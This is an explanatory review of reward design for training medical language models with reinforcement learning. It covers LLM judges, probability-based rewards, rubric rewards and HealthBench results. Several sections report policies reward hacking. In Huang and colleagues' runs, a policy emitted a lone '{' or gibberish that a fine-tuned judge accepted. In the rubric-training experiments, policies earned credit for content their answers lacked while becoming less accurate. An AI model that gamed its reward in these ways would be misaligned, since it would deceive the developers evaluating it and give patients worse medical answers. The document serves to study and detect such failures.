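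The embedding part can also reward wrong answers that the judge rejects. Suppose all five answers in a group have the right format and image type. One matches the reference, "no evidence of pneumothorax", and scores 1. A correct paraphrase passes the judge but falls below the similarity threshold, so it scores 0.66. An answer stating the opposite finding fails the judge but passes the threshold, so it scores 0.48. Two unrelated wrong answers get 0.145 each. The answer with the opposite finding then has an advantage of about −0.01, so the update barely discourages it.

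Some features of the comparison make the table harder to interpret. All the checkpoints were saved before reward hacking set in, so the scores show only how well each reward worked up to that point. Further training with a single reward would presumably have produced a worse model. If hacking forced the single-reward runs to stop earlier, they also had fewer steps in which to improve. The score for the judge and embedding together is the best of three weightings that Mullappilly and colleagues tried on the same tests (0.579, 0.582 and 0.589), so it is probably slightly inflated. They report no control run with the format reward alone.

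A language model, Qwen3-14B, also graded the tests. It is a larger relative of the judge in the reward and could share some of that judge's weaknesses. Replacing it with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 mini changed the results by no more than 0.005, and repeated evaluations differed by about 0.002. The gain from the full reward is much larger than these differences, but the 0.008 loss from string matching is only slightly larger. These figures also don't include the variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that string matching didn't help.

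Doctors preferred a MediX-R1 model's answers to those of three other models in 72.7% of cases. This is evidence that the finished model answers well, but the doctors didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Huang and colleagues studied in more detail how a judge that looks good before training can fail during it. They first measured the rules that judges are meant to replace. On science questions, the rules' recall (the share of correct answers they accept) was only 0.35 to 0.58, but their precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) was at least 0.98. These results are the source of the low figures for science questions in Gupta and Joshi's survey. In mathematics, recall fell as the models producing the answers became stronger.

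Their remedy was a hybrid checker that, like Xu and colleagues' TinyV, runs a model judge only on the answers that the rule rejects. On one set of mathematics problems, the rule alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers. Adding a general-purpose judge with 1.5 billion parameters raised this share to 96.8%, recovering half of the correct answers the rule had missed, but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

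Like TinyV, a hybrid checker uses the judge only on answers that the rule rejects, so it can't correct the rule's false positives. The judge also adds false positives of its own. Rules for mathematics accept very few wrong answers, but in medicine, a rule that checks only whether the answer contains the reference also accepts answers that negate the diagnosis. Strict equality would be a better first stage there, although the judge would then have to check more answers.

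Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their hybrids, once on mathematics and once on the science questions. The mathematics column shows the average over six tests, and the science column shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Checker in training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 41.4 |
| Rule and general-purpose judge | 57.3 | not reported |
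| Rule and existing trained judge | 57.0 | 45.0 |
| Rule and their own fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 35.9 |

The general-purpose judge raised the mathematics score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. In science, where the rule missed about half of the correct answers, the existing trained judge raised the score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.6 points. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about seven answers, but it is in the expected direction.

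The last row is surprising. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the general-purpose judge on about 20,000 examples whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On the answers that the rule rejected, this raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The fine-tuned judge was better by every measure available before the policy was trained, but training with it produced a worse policy, which ended slightly below the untrained model in science.

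To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared its grades with the training reward. The two stayed close for about 450 steps of the mathematics run. Then the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The policy had learned to write a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. The rule had correctly rejected these answers, but a hybrid checker sends the answers its rule rejects to the judge.

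Judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict, fine-tuned for the task or not, are often vulnerable to answers with no real content. The general-purpose judge had this weakness too, but the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger policy.

They recommend a discriminative judge, which outputs its verdict directly instead of reasoning first. An odd answer has fewer chances to mislead a judge that writes no intermediate text, and training on yes-or-no labels may teach the model to ignore irrelevant features of the wording. In a mathematics run with such a judge, xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and accuracy was still at its highest in the final steps. However, Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which xVerify was far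 more accurate than a rule checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

They also report that judges tend to err in the opposite direction from rules. On MATH-500, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The rule was the better reward there, with a $J$ of 0.90 against 0.50. It loses much of that advantage on free-text diagnoses, because it rejects so many correct ones. A developer who replaces exact match with a judge should still expect more false positives, which are the errors a policy can learn to produce.

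Huang and colleagues trained only on mathematics and general science, so it remains untested whether discriminative or hybrid judges are reliable on medical answers. Their monitoring method would be easy to apply to medicine. A strong judge or a physician could grade a small sample of answers at each checkpoint to detect when the training reward stops tracking correctness, which takes far less work than grading every answer.

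### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another group of methods avoids the judge altogether by using the policy's own probabilities. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced one called VeriFree. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$, but the program then discards whatever answer it would have given and puts the reference answer $y^*$ in its place. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that text:

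$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Good reasoning should make the reference answer more likely, so it gets a higher reward. The method needs no second model. It also doesn't grade the policy's own answer, so the policy gains nothing by writing a bare dash or an unfilled template.

The update has two parts. The first makes reasoning more likely in proportion to its reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, which amounts to supervised learning weighted by the reward.

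VeriFree has a close connection to exact match. If the policy sampled an answer $y$ after the same reasoning, and exact match paid 1 for the reference string and 0 for anything else, the expected reward would be

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

which is the VeriFree reward. VeriFree removes the luck of sampling a particular answer, but on average it pays the same as strict string matching.

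A reward equal to the policy's probability of writing the reference answer also penalizes synonyms. Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction" and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write "heart attack" 70% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 20% of the time and something wrong 10% of the time. Its answer would be right 90% of the time, but the reward is only 0.2. Suppose that after indecisive reasoning, it would write "myocardial infarction" 40% of the time and "pericarditis" 60% of the time. That reasoning gets a reward of 0.4, twice as much, although it leads to a wrong diagnosis more often than not.

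The supervised part of the update gradually shrinks this penalty by teaching the policy to say "myocardial infarction", but this narrows the policy to the answer key's phrasing, as one would expect exact match to do. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable wordings would be a better fix in principle, though someone would have to list them. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly.

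*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, so a single unlikely token has less effect on the score. In the paper's example, the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) have products of 0.006 and 0.032, which differ by a factor of five, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

Averaging token probabilities helps with paraphrases because different wording often makes only the first token unlikely. Suppose the reference is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia" and the policy would have written "long-standing SVT". The policy might give "chronic" a probability of 0.05, then give the next two words 0.8 and 0.95. (Real tokens are often shorter than these words.) The product is 0.04 and the average is 0.6. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions with human labels, RLPR's reward scored a correct answer above a wrong one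 about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model judge and 61% for a rule.

The average can be just as high when the answer contradicts the reference. If the reference is "no evidence of pneumothorax" and the policy has concluded that a pneumothorax is present, "no" may get a probability of 0.05. The remaining words are easy to predict once "no" is there, so they may get 0.7, 0.99 and 0.95, which brings the average to 0.67. The reversed finding then scores slightly higher than the correct paraphrase in the previous example, for much the same reason that it scored high on word overlap.

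These methods assume that a capable model's outputs are consistent enough for the model to evaluate them itself, an assumption that *DARL* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, states explicitly. In medicine, this requires the policy to have learned both the disease and the name the answer key uses for it. If the policy's training data contained "Wegener's granulomatosis" far more often than the current name, "granulomatosis with polyangiitis", the policy may give the current name a low probability even after a flawless diagnosis. RLPR reduces the penalty for such an answer, but reasoning that leads to the answer key's wording still earns a higher reward, and GRPO compares the two directly when they are in the same group.

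## Building a reward from a rubric

The rewards described so far all compare the policy's answer with one stored answer. Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for half an hour, that the pain is spreading into his left arm, and that he doesn't know what to do. Good replies to him share a few features, but no single reply could serve as the reference. A rubric lists those features as separate criteria, along with mistakes to avoid. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program turns the verdicts into a reward.

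### From verdicts to a number

A short rubric for this man's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +5 |
| Suggests chewing an aspirin unless he has a reason to avoid it | +3 |
| Explains that the symptoms could mean a heart attack | +2 |
| Suggests that he drive himself to hospital | −4 |

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

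$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This reward adds the weights of the desired criteria that the reply meets to the weights of the undesired ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight, which is 14 here. A reply that tells the man to call an ambulance, explains why, and doesn't mention driving, but leaves out the aspirin, earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 out of 14, or 0.79. An empty reply doesn't mention driving either, so it earns 4 out of 14, or 0.29.

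A reward of 0.29 for an empty reply looks odd, but in GRPO it makes no difference whether we use this formula or the one from OpenAI's HealthBench. HealthBench deducts points for mistakes and divides by the positive points available, which would give these two replies 7/10 and 0. If $S$ is the number of points after deductions, $P$ the total of the positive weights and $N$ the total size of the negative ones, the first formula equals $(S + N)/(P + N)$ and HealthBench's equals $S/P$. Both are straight-line functions of $S$, and standardising the rewards within a group removes the differences in shift and scale. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the denominator.

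Suppose the group also includes a perfect reply and one that mentions the ambulance and the heart attack but suggests driving as an alternative.

| Reply | First formula | HealthBench's formula | Advantage under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| Ambulance and explanation | 0.79 | 0.70 | +0.53 |
| Ambulance, explanation and driving | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.53 |
| Empty | 0.29 | 0 | −1.31 |

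The scale does matter if developers add another term to the reward, such as a length penalty, or if they skip groups whose rewards are too close together.

The weights have a larger effect. A reply that meets all three desired criteria but also suggests driving scores 10/14, or 0.71, while one that only tells the man to call an ambulance scores 9/14, or 0.64, though many doctors would prefer the second. A penalty above 5 for the driving advice would reverse the order, but someone has to foresee such combinations for every question.

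### Writing, weighting and judging the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Their time is expensive, so developers usually have language models write the rubrics for training. Some developers ask the model to assign points on the same scale. Others have it label each criterion as essential, important or optional, then convert the labels to numbers. Still others give every criterion the same weight.

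A judge can check one criterion per call or all of an answer's criteria in a single call. One of the training runs described below sampled about 124,000 answers, with an average of 11.5 criteria per question. It needed about 1.4 million verdicts but only about 124,000 calls to the judge, because each call covered all the criteria for one answer.

Judges differ widely in how well they do this. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with the majority vote of three leading models, using answers to 1,000 medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, disagreed with the majority on 7.9% of the verdicts, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed on 38.1%, nearly always because it gave credit that the majority withheld. This comparison did not measure agreement with doctors.

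Scoring an answer on several criteria reduces the effect of random judging errors. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, the error in a reward based on one yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of 0.30. With 12 equally weighted criteria, that falls to about 0.09. Errors in the same direction, such as those from Qwen's bias toward lenient verdicts, don't cancel out, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

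### One overall score instead

The simpler alternative is to have the judge rate the reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The judge can then mark a reply down for a mistake that nobody thought to list, but it also has to determine what a good reply contains and how much each part matters. With a rubric, the criteria already supply much of that knowledge. A small model may not have learned that aspirin helps in a heart attack, but it can probably check whether a reply mentions aspirin.

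Some evidence suggests that yes-or-no criteria make judges more reliable. *RubricsTree* (2026), a system for evaluating personal health assistants, compared a judge using such criteria with one that gave overall scores based on general principles. The criteria raised agreement with a panel of six experts from 0.291 to 0.876, measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 3,027 pairs of answers. Clinicians had approved one answer in each pair, and the other was a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they saw a rubric, and small judges gained most. The comparison favours rubrics, though, because a model apparently wrote them from the same approved answers that the judges were supposed to prefer. Rubrics written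 without those answers helped less but still beat a plain rating.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main test for policies trained with medical rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations come from synthetic generation and from people trying to find questions that models handle badly, rather than from real patients.

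Each conversation has its own rubric. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government project's public implementation of the test, reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

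Rubric-based training usually aims to improve scores on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.32 on it when the test came out. On the full HealthBench, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, while physicians who could consult replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). The unaided physicians may have scored low partly because doctors write shorter replies than models do and so cover fewer of the rubric's points.

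GPT-4.1 grades the replies, and OpenAI compared its grades with those of physicians using macro F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that a reply meets and one for finding those it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, as Borgohain and Mariathas report, and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A grader that answered "met" at random 77% of the time, as often as the physicians did, would score about 0.50.

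Attempts to repeat this comparison give mixed results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's health answers, found a macro F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians on 3,000 examples, and 0.681 between physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, found the opposite order on 52 English cases, where graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians scored 0.728. OpenAI's comparison also covers only the 34 general criteria that several physicians assessed. Most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation, so their reliability is less certain.

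Scores from different graders are not comparable, and a change of grader can look like the effect of a whole training run. *InfiMed-ORBIT* reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without further training, scored 7.0 out of 100 on HealthBench-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 24.4 with Qwen2.5-72B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a similar gap. It scored 0.205 on part of HealthBench-Hard with GPT-4o-mini, the default grader in Inspect Evals, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, although the samples differed.

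### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, half of them about diagnosis. They gave it the reference answer to each question as a stand-in for expert guidance, and it produced an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric gives the most weight to using the formula and recommending about 150 mEq, and somewhat less to explaining why the first dose is only partial. A policy can therefore earn credit for a correct method even if it gets the dose wrong. But the 150 mEq figure comes from the reference answer, so any mistake there would carry over to the rubric.

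They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately, and a program added up the weights of the criteria the answer met. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. A third version used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

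The implicit version did best overall, ahead of the weighted sum. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on the judge's plain rating. The general criteria worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are brittle, but the wording of the pitfalls may also have caused problems. Gunjal and colleagues write that pitfalls are phrased so that meeting one is good, as in "avoids misinformation". But in their published instructions, they tell GPT-4o to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. If the explicit version used such wording with a weight of +0.9, it rewarded answers for leaving out those risks.

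They also ran a more controlled comparison on HealthBench itself, training on about 3,500 conversations and testing on 1,000 others, which let them include the physicians' own rubrics. All the rubric runs in the table use the implicit version.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's plain rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
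| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. The weakest rubric tied with the rating that used a reference answer (32.0 against 31.7), although Gunjal and colleagues say the rubric clearly won. In the Inspect Evals results, a score from 250 conversations has a standard error of about 2 points, which suggests about 1 point for 1,000 conversations. By that standard, the physicians' rubrics and those the model wrote with reference answers also did about equally well.

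In further runs, weighting the criteria by importance did not clearly improve results. The full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Leaving out the pitfalls gave the same score, and leaving out the importance labels gave 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. An apparently identical run with the full rubrics scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

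The model that wrote the rubrics also mattered less than one might expect. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could gain by learning what that judge scores highly. Every reward in the table except imitation shares this advantage, but the rubric-trained policies were also trained on a task closer to the test. Rubric style seems to have mattered less, since training on the physicians' rubrics, which came from the same benchmark as the test, brought no advantage over training on model-written ones. The reference answers came from that benchmark too, so the model-written rubrics were not fully independent of it. Gunjal and colleagues did find a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions, but those policies were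 trained on science questions, so the result doesn't settle the matter for medicine.

### InfiMed-ORBIT

*InfiMed-ORBIT* applies rubrics to consultations, in which the policy continues a conversation between a patient and a doctor. The smallest training set has 2,082 dialogues. For each dialogue, a program finds the most similar conversations in HealthBench and gives their rubrics to another model, DeepSeek-R1, as examples. DeepSeek-R1 then writes 5 to 25 new criteria, each worth −10 to 10 points, and is instructed not to copy the examples. A negative criterion must describe something visible in the reply, such as false reassurance about a serious symptom, and cannot use phrases like "fails to ask".

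The policy is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the training judge is Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The reward is the sum of the points for the criteria a reply meets, including criteria with negative points. The program skips groups whose rewards are nearly equal. The table shows scores on HealthBench-Hard, graded by GPT-4.1.

| | Before training | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
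| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

With 8,000 dialogues, the overall score was 33.6. These are large gains for a small model, mostly in completeness. Accuracy improved much less, and communication got worse. The paper compares the result with other models but not with the same policy trained on the same dialogues with a different reward, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rubrics and how much any reasonable judge would have produced.

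The choice of rubric writer mattered a great deal here. In shorter comparisons graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained policy scored 7.2. Training with rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score to 20.3 and 21.3, but rubrics from GPT-5-Chat and GPT-4.1 raised it only to 11.0 and 10.0. The paper attributes GPT-5-Chat's vague criteria to OpenAI's restrictions on medical content. GPT-4.1's rubrics had no special advantage, even though GPT-4.1 is the test's official grader.

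Removing easy criteria or dialogues saved computation but didn't improve the policy. When criteria that the untrained policy already met more than three-quarters of the time were dropped, the number of criteria fell from 25,020 to 14,411 and the score went from 20.2 to 19.9. Keeping only the hardest third of the dialogues lowered the score to 14.5.

The training judge and the test grader are different models, which is better than in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But the training and test rubrics share a style by design. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training rubrics with HealthBench rubrics as examples, the same point scale and instructions to cover the same five aspects of quality. The main text says that the examples exclude HealthBench-Hard, but the appendix describes using all 5,000 rubrics. To rule out leakage, the paper plots embeddings of HealthBench's general and Hard criteria and finds that the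 two sets differ. But the plot omits the criteria DeepSeek-R1 wrote, which are the ones that shaped the policy. *MetaRubric* (2026) matches the test rubrics' style even more closely, because it starts from the physicians' rubrics for the rest of HealthBench and tests on the Hard subset.

In one of the paper's examples, a yes-or-no verdict records a dangerous error as an omission. A parent asks how much adult cough syrup to give a 10-year-old. One criterion requires the dose by age, such as 10 to 20 mg for ages 6 to 12. The untrained model suggests 60 mg. The judge marks the criterion as unmet because the reply gives no dose by age, and doesn't mention the overdose in its explanation.

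### ConRub-Med

ConRub-Med, which Zhu and colleagues released in August 2026, gives such an error −1 instead of 0 under the three-way scoring described earlier. All criteria have equal weight. Each describes something a good answer should contain, so the model writing the rubric doesn't have to predict specific mistakes.

To reduce errors in the rubrics, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each write 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes faulty criteria and groups equivalent ones. Only criteria that all three models proposed are kept, up to ten per question, and every rubric also gets two general criteria for factual correctness and appropriateness. The resulting dataset has 5,166 questions, 70% of them from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Requiring agreement doesn't protect against errors that the three models share, and it discards useful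 criteria that only one of them proposed.

Ties are another problem for rubrics, because eight good answers may all meet every criterion. When all eight rewards in a group are equal, ConRub-Med splits the answers at random into four pairs. A judge picks the better answer in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

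In one tied pair, both answers calculated a radiation dose rate of 2.136. One gave the correct unit, millirem per hour, but the other read the figure as millirem per second and multiplied it by 3,600. The criterion judge marked both answers as meeting all seven criteria, even though one criterion required 2.14 millirem per hour. The pairwise judge chose the correct answer in both presentation orders.

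Zhu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The middle column of the table shows the average score on their five multiple-choice medical tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those on length or format.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Multiple choice | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from one model (three runs) | 23.6 to 26.0 | 52.2 to 54.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
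| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| With three-way scoring | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| With pairwise tie-breaking | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

Consensus rubrics added at least 6.7 points on HealthBench-Hard compared with rubrics from any one model, and three-way scoring added another 3.7. Three-way scoring also seems to have discouraged padding, since answers late in training averaged 4,738 tokens, compared with 5,223 under yes-or-no scoring. Training hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so nearly all of the improvement in the paper's medical average comes from HealthBench-Hard.

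The IFEval recovery from 44.4 to 74.7 is hard to explain. Zhu and colleagues credit tie-breaking, but only 847 of 15,456 groups were tied, and the judge gave a consistent preference in just 90 of them, or 0.6% of all groups. Those 90 groups may have had an outsized effect because they were spread over 77 of the 483 updates. With only one training run per setting, both the recovery and the collapse before it could also be due to chance.

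ConRub-Med's final model scored 38.98, the average of three evaluations that ranged from 37.94 to 40.02. *InfiMed-ORBIT* reached 37.30 with more than five times as many training prompts. Given that spread, the two methods are roughly level on this test.

Two medical experts also compared the consensus rubrics with rubrics from a single model, without knowing which was which. They rated 136 criteria of each kind for 17 questions. Both experts judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-model criteria. Nearly all criteria of both kinds were rated medically correct, and the two kinds didn't clearly differ in correctness, in how often a criterion asked for a single thing, or in how often it repeated another. When a criterion had to pass on all four measures, the consensus rubrics' lead shrank to 3 percentage points for one expert and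 6 for the other, and neither difference was statistically clear. The study supports the claim that agreement between models filters out irrelevant criteria. The experts didn't see the trained model's answers, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer them.

ConRub-Med has the least overlap between training and testing of the three projects. Qwen3-32B judged the training answers, while GPT-4.1 graded the test. The prompt for writing criteria contained no HealthBench examples, and a search for duplicate questions found none from HealthBench-Hard. Some similarity in style remains, because the prompt calls for wide coverage, including alternative diagnoses, warning signs and when to seek care, and HealthBench also weights completeness heavily.

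On HealthBench-Hard, the trained policy, with only 4 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 Mini (37.7) and far outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.6), the three models that wrote its rubrics. But it answered only 17% of the MedXpertQA exam questions correctly, while those models answered between 37% and 46%. This suggests that it had learned to write replies that score well on a rubric while knowing much less medicine than they did.

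## How rubric rewards come apart from answer quality

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which is a checker error. Or it may apply every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers, which is a specification error. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured both kinds of error in the same training runs.

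### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers to 300 other prompts, using the same kind of rubric. The panel's grades did not affect training.

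To see what each judge was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria the judge had just begun to credit. Let $N$ be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, let $U$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it, and let $w$ be its weight. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

summed over all prompts and criteria. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

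Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training, but under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained under the weak judge, showed a rise similar to the smaller policy's.

Some of this is noise in the judge's verdicts rather than hacking. A judge sometimes changes its verdict on an answer that has barely changed, and these reversals also count as new credits. They make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows, so the rate could rise somewhat even if the policy didn't learn to exploit the judge. But random reversals go in both directions, so they can't explain why the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

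HealthBench gave an outside check. GPT-4.1 graded answers to the same 1,000 conversations throughout training.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain over the second half of training. (Mahmoud and colleagues write a quarter, but their scores give 19%.) It still finished well above the untrained model. Each judge was used in only one run, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

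A second medical experiment supports the result. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench-Hard. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model's answers rose to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their medical and science runs. They used GPT-5.4 to describe each error and a smaller model to sort the descriptions into types. Medical examples show these types most clearly, and the first two use the earlier rubric for the man with chest pain.

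- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The rubric asks the reply to suggest chewing an aspirin unless he has a reason to avoid it. The reply says only "chew an aspirin", and the judge gives full credit. The missing half matters if he is allergic to it.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The rubric asks for an explanation that the symptoms could mean a heart attack. The reply tells him to call an ambulance but doesn't say why, and the judge treats the reason as implied.
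- **A related concept (29.4%).** One criterion in the dataset requires the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge making this error would accept "blood volume increases in pregnancy", which is on the right topic but doesn't make that claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of error types were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore more likely learned to write a lot of text that came close to meeting the criteria than to use a single trick, like the gibberish that fooled Huang and colleagues' judge.

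*MetaRubric* tested for such errors. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion required and leaving the general remarks. When judging the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have failed to delete some of the required content, so the true error rates could be lower. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

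For GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues list 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to the 17.1% of verdicts on which the judge disagreed with the panel, so they are shares of all verdicts and can't be used directly to calculate $J$, which requires separate rates for unmet and met criteria. If the panel considered 30% of the criteria met, the judge would have credited 10.3/70, or 15%, of the unmet ones and rejected 6.8/30, or 23%, of the met ones. That gives a $J$ of about 0.63, while putting the published figures straight into the formula gives 0.83. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes these figures alongside true conditional rates for mathematics judges, which makes rubric judges look more accurate by comparison than they are.

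### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The strong judge mostly applied the rubrics correctly, so training with it should have produced a better policy if the rubrics captured what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

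| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

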